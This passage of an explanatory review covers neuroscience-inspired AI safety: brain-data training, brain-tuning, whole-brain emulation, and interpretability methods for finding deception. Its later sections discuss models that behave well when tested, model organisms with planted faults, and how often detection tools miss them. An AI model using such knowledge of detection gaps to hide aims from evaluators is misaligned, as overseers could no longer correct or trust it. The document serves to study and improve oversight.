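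Several groups tried to pass on the brain's robustness instead. The researchers behind *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019) recorded about 8,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice looking at greyscale photographs. They fitted a model to the recordings to remove noise, then trained an image classifier with an extra term in its loss:

new loss = classification loss + α × mismatch(S_network, S_mouse)

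Here S is the similarity between the responses to two pictures, and α sets how much the mismatch counts. The classifier therefore had to learn its categories while also responding similarly to pictures that produced similar responses in the mouse's V1. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) instead trained a network to classify pictures and predict monkey V1 responses at the same time, and tested it on 14 kinds of image corruption.

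Mineault and colleagues collected the results of four such projects. The table gives the largest gain from each.

| Recordings | How researchers used them | Test | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 mouse V1 neurons | matching similarities | random noise | 22.5% |
| 188 monkey IT neurons | matching similarities (CKA) | adversarial changes | 20.9% |
| 102 monkey V1 neurons | a first stage built to resemble V1 | strong adversarial changes | 37.1% |
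| 458 monkey V1 neurons | predicting responses while classifying | 14 kinds of corruption | 9.0% |

These gains are less impressive than they look, because most of the comparisons were with networks that had no other defence. The attacks in the IT experiment were also very weak. Assuming that brightness ran from 0 to 1, they could change each pixel by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the usual 256-level scale.

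Mineault and colleagues used a simulation to see how brain data might compare with adversarial training. A robust network stood in for the brain, and a second network learned from it on a simple artificial dataset. With the smallest training set, the second network classified 45% of attacked examples correctly when it learned only the labels, and 62% when it also learned to match the similarities among the robust network's representations. Adversarial training alone reached 68%. Combining the two methods added at most about one percentage point, which developers could also gain by roughly doubling the computing power used for adversarial training. In a version with small photographs, noise in the robust network's activations reduced the benefit of matching, and enough noise eliminated it.

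The roadmap concludes that neural data offer a "rather narrow" direct path to robustness. It is more optimistic that understanding how brains achieve robustness will inspire new algorithms.

Later work has also raised doubts about whether the mouse recordings were necessary. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) found a correlation of 0.83 between the similarities in the mouse model and those calculated directly from the pixels, and proposes using the pixels instead, which requires no recordings. This may not apply to networks with a built-in V1 stage, for which *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that a match to real neurons matters.

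If brains are robust because of how they represent pictures, we might expect robust networks to be more brain-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) tested this with nine adversarially trained networks and found them no more similar to monkey V4 and IT than ordinary networks were, although they had become less similar to ordinary networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues that robust networks do not necessarily categorize things as people do, but it cites a study in which robust networks predicted human auditory cortex substantially better. Brains may also have less robustness to copy than researchers had assumed, as *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) suggests.

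### How much recording it would take

Mineault and colleagues suggest building digital twins of the visual system and using their cleaner predictions in place of raw recordings. They combined ten studies to estimate how much data this would take. The share of explainable variance that a twin predicts for a neuron rises with recording time, t, roughly as

share = σ(a log t + c)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1. Reaching 80% would take about 3 hours of recording in monkey V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in monkey V4. A session with the electrodes most laboratories would use lasts at most 3 to 4 hours, so V4 would need implants or repeated sessions.

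These are best-case figures, because researchers mostly trained and tested the twins on similar pictures. They also depend on the twin's core, the shared part that turns a picture into features. If the core can account for only 60% of a neuron's explainable variance, more recordings of that neuron won't raise the prediction above 60%. Cores also improve slowly with more data. In one set of mouse data, the value of a was 1.13 for fitting a single neuron but only 0.15 for the core. If the logarithms are natural ones, going from 50% to 67% takes about 1.8 times as much data for the neuron and 100 times as much for the core. Laboratories can pool recordings from many animals to train the core, though.

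The roadmap describes digital twins of animal visual areas as feasible with current technology, and human ones as more speculative. For safety, the most useful recordings would be of neurons responding to adversarial images, and the roadmap identifies the shortage of these recordings as a bottleneck.

### Brain-tuning

Work on language relies mostly on fMRI. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, wanted to fix a weakness that Oota and colleagues had found: speech models predict the brain's language regions mainly from simple features of sound. They used scans of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories, and tuned a separate copy of each model for each person:

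1. Pair each stretch of audio with the matching brain scan, allowing for the delay in the blood response.
2. Keep only the voxels with a noise ceiling above 0.4, which leaves 30,000 to 50,000 per person.
3. Average the model's activations over the stretch of audio and add a linear layer that predicts every voxel from them.
4. Measure the squared error and use backpropagation to adjust the linear layer and the model's own transformer layers.
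5. Stop when predictions for two stories kept out of training no longer improve, then test on another new story.

This changes the network's weights, whereas fitting an encoding model leaves them unchanged. Researchers want the model to keep what it has learned after they remove the linear layer and use the model for something else.

Moussa and colleagues tried this on Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that processes sound, each with about 90 million parameters. Predictions for the language regions improved by about 30% in the first two models but not significantly in Whisper. After tuning, the predictions of all three depended less on simple sound features. The models also did better at five of six tasks, including recognising speech and telling types of sentence apart. On the sixth, recognising emotion, one model improved slightly and two got slightly worse.

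Scans paired with the wrong audio did not produce these gains, so the content of the scans mattered. Tuning on the activations of a larger speech model generally helped less than tuning on scans.

In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) tuned Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT on brain data from three people together, with about 16 hours of audio each. For new people, the tuned models needed only a fifth as much data to match the original models' best predictions of brain responses, and with all the data their predictions were up to 50% better. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) found that tuning on fMRI can also improve predictions of electrical recordings, so the models probably learn more than patterns specific to the scanner.

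These results are useful to neuroscientists who want better models of the brain, but the case for using brain data in AI development is weaker. Moussa and Toneva also tuned a speech model on the activations of Llama 2, a text language model, which improved performance on their two language tasks as much as tuning on brain scans eventually did. A developer can generate Llama 2's activations for any recording in minutes, without scanning anyone.

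### Language models made less brain-like

Merlin and Toneva made language models less brain-like and found that they became worse at language tasks. They mention the hope that brain-like models will be safer, but their experiment did not test it. They trained small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama to predict words well and fMRI recordings badly. An added layer learned to predict the recordings from the model's activations. The researchers reversed the sign of that layer's gradient before it reached the model, so the gradient pushed the model toward activations that made the recordings harder to predict.

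The comparison models got the same extra training but with the scans in shuffled order, so the training should not have removed information about the brain. Merlin and Toneva kept only the pairs of models that predicted words about equally well but differed significantly in how well they predicted brain activity.

The difference between the two groups, measured on more than 200 language datasets, was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it fell just short of significance with one set of scans (p = 0.055). Results were inconsistent with the other set, where the training had removed less of the brain-related information. Models tuned to match brain data beat the shuffled comparison models in every setting but did not always beat the original models, so part of their advantage over the shuffled models may have been recovery from damage that the extra training caused.

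All of these tests measured linguistic knowledge. Each used a simple classifier to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from the model's activations. The tests covered syntax, meaning, word structure, discourse and reasoning, but not whether a model would lie, follow instructions or pursue a harmful goal. Losing grammatical information would not necessarily make a model less honest, and a model that kept all of it could still deceive people.

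### Moral judgements

Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) have come closest to testing values, in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*. In 450 training runs, they fine-tuned four models related to BERT on fMRI scans, on a set of written moral questions called ETHICS, or on both. The scans were of people who had read about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated how wrong each was.

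The scans did not help. The largest model, DeBERTa, predicted new scans with an average correlation of 0.271 before training and 0.273 after training on both kinds of data. BERT-large's correlation went from 0.217 to 0.213. Predictions were no better in brain areas linked to moral reasoning than in visual areas, the control. Adding the scans did not consistently improve answers to the moral questions either. RoBERTa's average accuracy was 80.6% with the scans and 79.0% without them, while DeBERTa's was 52.9% with them and 64.1% without.

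Mineault and colleagues suggest that the researchers may have had too little data. They recommend recording a few people for tens or hundreds of hours each, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet clearly shown a safety benefit from fine-tuning on brain data. They estimate that speech carries about 39 bits of information per second and many other kinds of behaviour about 10. The best fMRI decoding they found reached about 7, with expensive equipment. It would usually be cheaper to ask people what they think, so scans make most sense for things people can't or won't report, such as intuitions or hidden motives.

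Even if this experiment succeeded, the model would only have learned what people consider wrong, and it could use that knowledge to avoid harm or to hide it. The roadmap offers a possible solution, which is to train a model to predict brain activity as an intermediate step and make its final answer depend on that prediction, so that it copies how a person decides as well as the verdict. This might work if the recordings captured the relevant part of the decision, but the failure with moral judgements gives little reason to assume that they do.

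### Simulating a whole brain

A simulated person might seem to avoid this problem, because their motives would come with the rest of their mind. Mineault and colleagues discuss three arguments from the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the safety of such simulations: we have long experience of understanding people, a simulation should inherit human values, and the huge effort of scanning a brain would give society time to prepare. They object to all three, because a simulation might think far faster than we do, it might inherit aggression and a desire for power, and early simulations might speed up work on later ones. But they argue that a simulation only has to be safer than the alternatives.

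Brain data would also have to arrive in time to make AI systems safer. The roadmap estimates that mapping the wiring of a human brain with electron microscopes would cost $20–59 trillion, mostly to pay people to check the software's tracing of each neuron. Newer optical methods might bring this below $1 billion within ten years if they remove the need for checking. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that a few hundred researchers worldwide are working on the problem.

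A wiring map would still leave out much of what a simulation needs, such as the rules for how connections change as a person learns. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that getting these rules slightly wrong might have effects like those of long-term drug use, producing a recognisable person with altered emotions and personality. That would undermine the main reason for expecting a simulation to be safe. The post estimates that one simulation running at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips. Its author expects AI to reach human-level general intelligence well before anyone can simulate a human brain.

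Mineault and colleagues also consider a cheaper option, the embodied digital twin. This model learns to control a virtual body from brain recordings and behaviour, without copying every connection in the brain. They hope brain data would rule out many unsafe forms of intelligence, but say this premise needs careful examination.

### Whether brain research speeds up AI

Fellous and colleagues trace the major leaps in AI to neuroscience, including convolutional networks, which drew on studies of the visual cortex. If they are right, learning more about brains could also make AI more powerful before anyone knows how to control it. The brain-tuning results already point in this direction, since the gains were in the models' ability to do tasks.

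Mineault and colleagues respond by favouring projects that would improve safety without adding much capability. The LessWrong post offers a different kind of reassurance, estimating that an extra $100 million for brain simulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. (This is a rough figure from an appendix that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, mostly wrote.)

But if brain research adds so little to AI's abilities, its supporters need a reason to expect it to add much more to safety. Researchers could test whether it does by tuning one copy of a conversational model on brain scans and another copy on a different model's activations, then comparing how often each copy deceives people or ignores their instructions.

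## What neuroscience methods offer the checking of AI systems

Counting how often a model deceives people works only if the deception shows in its answers. A model with an unwanted aim might behave well whenever it could tell it was being tested, so safety researchers also want to check what happens inside it. This is one purpose of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Its researchers already use lesions, single-unit recording and searches for directions in activation space. They have far better access to the networks they study than neuroscientists have to brains, but they face many of the same problems in interpreting results.

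### Olah's list and the processor

Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) gives six reasons why a network should be easier to understand than a brain. Three of them are the kinds of access already described: researchers can record every unit, read every weight and change any part. (Even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would not show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits.) The other three are less obvious:

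- Many units share the same weights, which leaves fewer different ones to study. The human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, have about 1,000 distinct units.
- When researchers generate a picture that strongly activates a unit, whatever appears in it is there because it raised the activation. This helps to tell a dog-head detector from a unit that responds only to ears.
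- Everyone can study exactly the same network. Olah's colleagues all know which unit in InceptionV1 detects cars.

He adds that no animal has to suffer for this research, although he thinks people should ask whether networks might someday deserve moral consideration too.

Shared weights make inspection easier mainly in convolutional networks. Transformers also reuse their weights at every position in the text, but the large language models in the lesion experiments on 46 tasks still had over a million different units in their feed-forward layers, too many to inspect by hand.

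Jonas and Kording had the same full access to their processor that researchers have to an artificial network, and their analyses still didn't find the adders. Full access removes noise and missing data, but an investigator also needs an idea of what to look for. Access does make it easy to discard a wrong idea, and Lindsay's proposal to test every hypothesis with a new experiment on the same network depends on this.

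Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked neuroscientists for their help in a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. The talk is not online, but a neuroscientist who attended describes it in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). Olah argued that language models have neurons, as brains do, and are easier to study, so if we can't understand them we probably can't understand brains. He also said there were "two to three years" left to make a difference to AI's impact. The audience applauded a hostile question. The attendee agreed with Olah's technical points but thought he had misjudged the audience. In her experience, most neuroscientists who wanted to study intelligent systems have moved to AI, and those who stayed want to understand animals.

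That is a reason to expect few volunteers, but neuroscience can still supply the ideas that the processor study lacked. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people can report information when the brain shares it widely among its specialised systems. Inspired by this theory, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic said they had found a part of the activity in a language model's middle layers that the model can report. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who had helped develop the theory, responded in *A commentary on "Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models"*.

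### Deception at three levels

Marr's three levels can also help researchers to decide what to look for. In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, Zhonghao He and colleagues recommend studying deception at all of them:

- At the computational level, researchers would ask what counts as a lie for an AI system, what purpose deception serves in its behaviour, and what determines whether it lies or tells the truth.
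- At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the true state of the world and an intention to deceive, and how it combines the two into an answer.
- At the implementation level, they would ask which units, heads and layers do this, and whether these are in one place or spread through the network.

Most interpretability research has been about implementation, and the paper describes the computational level as relatively neglected. This neglect matters when researchers study lying, because a false answer may be a lie, an honest mistake or a line in a requested story. If they look for units that are more active during false answers in general, they may find units that track fiction or uncertainty. With a definition of lying, they would know which comparison to make, for example between lies and honest mistakes on the same questions.

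"Interpretable" also means different things in the two fields (Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko, 2022, *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*). AI researchers want to know how each part of a model contributes to its output. Neuroscientists want the parts to correspond to something in neuroscience, such as a brain area or feedback between areas. Kar and colleagues think the two projects can share some techniques, such as generating inputs that activate a chosen feature, but can otherwise proceed independently.

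Someone checking a model for unwanted aims needs the first kind of interpretability, because a part's similarity to the brain may be a poor guide to whether it causes the behaviour in question. In the experiment with icon patterns, an attention head's similarity to human EEG was almost unrelated to its effect on the answer.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the task. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of voxels they tested. If a scan has 10,000 voxels without any real signal, and researchers accept every voxel with p < 0.001, they should expect

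10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false positives

One simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 10,000 voxels, keeping the chance of any false positive below 5% requires p < 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005, for each voxel. The problem of false positives is worse in a large language model. Someone who tests 1.3 million units for a response to lies, with a threshold of 0.001, should expect about 1,300 to pass by chance even if none of them responds to lies.

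*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to artificial networks. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it can serve as a control, as the dead salmon did. The paper collects studies in which popular methods produced plausible findings from random networks.

| Method | What it is supposed to find | Result with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | the parts of an input that affect the answer most | maps that can still look sensible |
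| Probes | a property that a simple classifier can read from the activations | high accuracy for some properties |
| Sparse autoencoders | directions with a recognisable meaning | features that seem interpretable |
| Circuit discovery | a small set of parts that carries out a task | many incompatible circuits, in toy networks |
| Causal abstraction | a match between the network's states and the steps of a simple algorithm | matches that the network never learned |

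Correcting for the number of tests won't fix most of these, because the effects can be well above chance. Random layers scramble the words of a sentence without destroying all the information in them. If a review contains the word "awful", the activations will probably still differ from those for "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference. The paper therefore recommends comparing the trained network with randomised copies of itself. Researchers apply the same method to B copies and calculate

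p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, which is just under 0.05.

One test used probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations. The probes did much better than chance at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. A third test used the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the locations of places from their names. The word vectors alone, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about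 38%, and the last trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. This suggests that the model does learn something about geography, but much of the location information was already in its word vectors.

A failed test leaves researchers without evidence that training put the information in a layer, though the information may still be there. Among other controls, shuffling the labels shows how well a probe can do when there is nothing to learn, and randomising one block of layers shows what that block adds. Some of these controls need no retraining, so the computation required is a poor reason to leave them out, even with a large model.

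### When several explanations fit

Comparison with random copies would not reveal the problem of parts that can replace each other, which makes lesions hard to interpret. In the paper's example, a tiny network copies its input, X, to two units, A and B, and gives the output

Y = A or B

Researchers can test an explanation of a network by lesioning everything outside the parts it names and checking whether the network still works. If two parts, A and B, both perform a function and either is enough on its own, three explanations pass: A does it, B does it, or both do. Choosing the simplest explanation rules out the correct one, that both do, and gives no way to decide between the other two.

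Forcing units on can settle the matter. The table shows what each explanation predicts when the input is 0.

| Explanation | Output if A is forced to 1 | Output if B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| The real network | 1 | 1 |

If Y were a harmful behaviour and a developer removed A because they believed "A does it", the behaviour would continue. Real networks have far more parts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish between the explanations. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits and how much the result varies between datasets and random starting points.

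### Models with a planted fault

Researchers can test a method on random networks to measure how often it finds something that isn't there. To measure how often it misses something real, they need models with a known fault, so they build model organisms of misalignment. Some of these models have worrying faults, such as a tendency to recommend reckless investments. Others have harmless quirks that stand in for such faults, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. An investigator who hasn't been told about the fault or quirk then tries to find it.

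This is the same idea as model recovery, with the same limit. Success shows that the method can find faults that researchers planted, but doesn't establish that it would find one that arose by itself. Two studies suggest that success with planted faults is weaker evidence about natural ones than it seems.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 such models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Their makers had created them by narrow fine-tuning, which uses only a small range of material. For each model, the researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through the versions from before and after this training and calculated, over the first few tokens,

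difference = average activation after − average activation before

The difference revealed the planted fault even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers translated the difference into words, they got terms like "culinary" for a model with false beliefs about cakes. When they added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote, the model produced text similar to the text it had learned from.

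They then gave these results to an AI agent, which could also ask each model five questions. The agent identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. On a scale of 1 to 5 for detail, the first agent scored at least 4 for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

Minder and colleagues treat these strong results mainly as a warning about the test. If every training text is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by representing cakes faintly in its activations, whatever the input, which they see as a form of overfitting. In two of the three models they examined, removing the difference made predictions worse on the special training texts and better on ordinary ones. Broader training, of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot, left little or no trace. Adding one unrelated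 text for every ten special ones made the traces much weaker, though in one model it also weakened the false beliefs.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, asked how much it matters how a model is trained when the resulting behaviour is the same. They used seven methods to train 61 models, each with about a billion parameters, to have one of three quirks: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk would show it about equally often. They also made 96 "distilled" models, which learned a quirk only from another model's answers.

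One of the detection tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The investigator didn't know the quirk and had only activations from prompts unrelated to it. The table shows how often this method identified the quirk.

| How the model got its quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, with the quirk built into the model's original preference training | 10.8% |
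| Distilled, all teachers | 16.3% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on invented documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on preferences between pairs of answers | 5.6% |

The second row is probably the most realistic case of direct training, because the model learned the quirk alongside everything else at that stage. Distilled models may be hard to read because they learn from another model's ordinary-sounding answers and are never trained on the odd texts that gave that model its quirk. Three other detection tools also gave very uneven results, and the training method that made a quirk hardest to detect in one case often didn't in another. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so random variation in training probably isn't the main cause of these differences.

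The two studies found different effects of unrelated text. With equal amounts of special and unrelated text, Szablewski and colleagues found that the oracle did worse in two of eight comparisons, better in two and about the same in four. Unlike Minder and colleagues, they kept the strength of the quirk constant, so some of the improvement in the earlier study may have come from weaker quirks.

The models in the newer study were all small, and their quirks were harmless. A large model that hides a serious aim could be easier or harder to interpret. The best results generally required a copy of the model from before it acquired the quirk. A developer who planted a fault has such a copy, but if a fault developed gradually during ordinary training, it might be unclear which earlier version to compare with.

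### Lesions and single units in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) mentions proposals to include results from sparse autoencoders in such arguments. Suppose a developer finds 200 units that are more active when a model lies than when it makes honest mistakes, and the result holds up in comparison with random copies.

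This supports the claim that the model's activations contain information about lying, but it doesn't show that the model uses these units to lie. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from human vision in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers can read an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

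If lesioning the 200 units makes the model lie less, and lesioning 200 random units doesn't, the developer can say that the original units contribute to lying on the test prompts. What they contribute is still uncertain. They might represent the truth, the intention to deceive, or something that later layers need for any confident answer. Hu and colleagues describe a song region in the brains of zebra finches. Suddenly silencing this region disrupts the bird's singing at once, but after a permanent lesion the singing recovers. The sudden loss had disturbed other circuits that could work without the region once they had adjusted. A lesion in a network is always sudden in this sense unless researchers retrain the network afterwards, so it can exaggerate what a part does. Localisation illusions are another reason for caution.

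A lesion can also make a part seem less important than it is. When researchers remove an attention head, later parts of the model sometimes compensate, by amounts that vary with the input. Something similar happened in an experiment on mice. When researchers briefly silenced a motor planning area on one side of the brain, its activity quickly returned to normal afterwards. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the mouse had to move. Each side could evidently restore the other, which silencing only one side could not have shown. If removing the 200 units had no effect on lying, the developer could conclude only that removing those units alone is not enough to change it.

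People writing a safety case would most like to show that a model has no mechanism for deception, but this is the hardest claim to support. Confirming one such mechanism is enough to stop a release, but researchers who find none may have looked in the wrong place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers using sparse autoencoders and similar tools often analyse a simpler model that imitates the original, and that two networks can give the same outputs in different ways. Finding no deception circuit in the imitation therefore doesn't establish that the original has none.

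Model organisms can at least put a number on a clean result. Let q be the chance of a fault before the test and d the share of such faults that the method detects. If the method never raises a false alarm, then

chance of a fault after a clean result = q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)]

With q at 10%, a detection rate of 91% would reduce the chance of a fault to about 1%. A rate of 16.3%, the oracle's average for distilled models, would reduce it only to 8.5%. The two rates come from different tools and tests, so they aren't a fair comparison of methods, but they show how much the conclusion depends on which planted faults resemble the real one, which nobody knows at present.

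Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once thought interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* explains why he changed his mind. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend it as one of several layers of defence, and note that the link between understanding a model and making it safer remains largely untested. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* considers it feasible now to use interpretability more modestly, to help evaluators form hypotheses. For example, if artificially activating a group of units makes a model lie about its work, evaluators can look for ordinary prompts that activate the same units and check whether the model lies then too.

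Any such result applies to one set of weights. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a network can keep the same algorithm during training while the parts that carry it out change. A developer who relied on the 200 units to monitor a model would have to find them again and repeat the lesions after every update.
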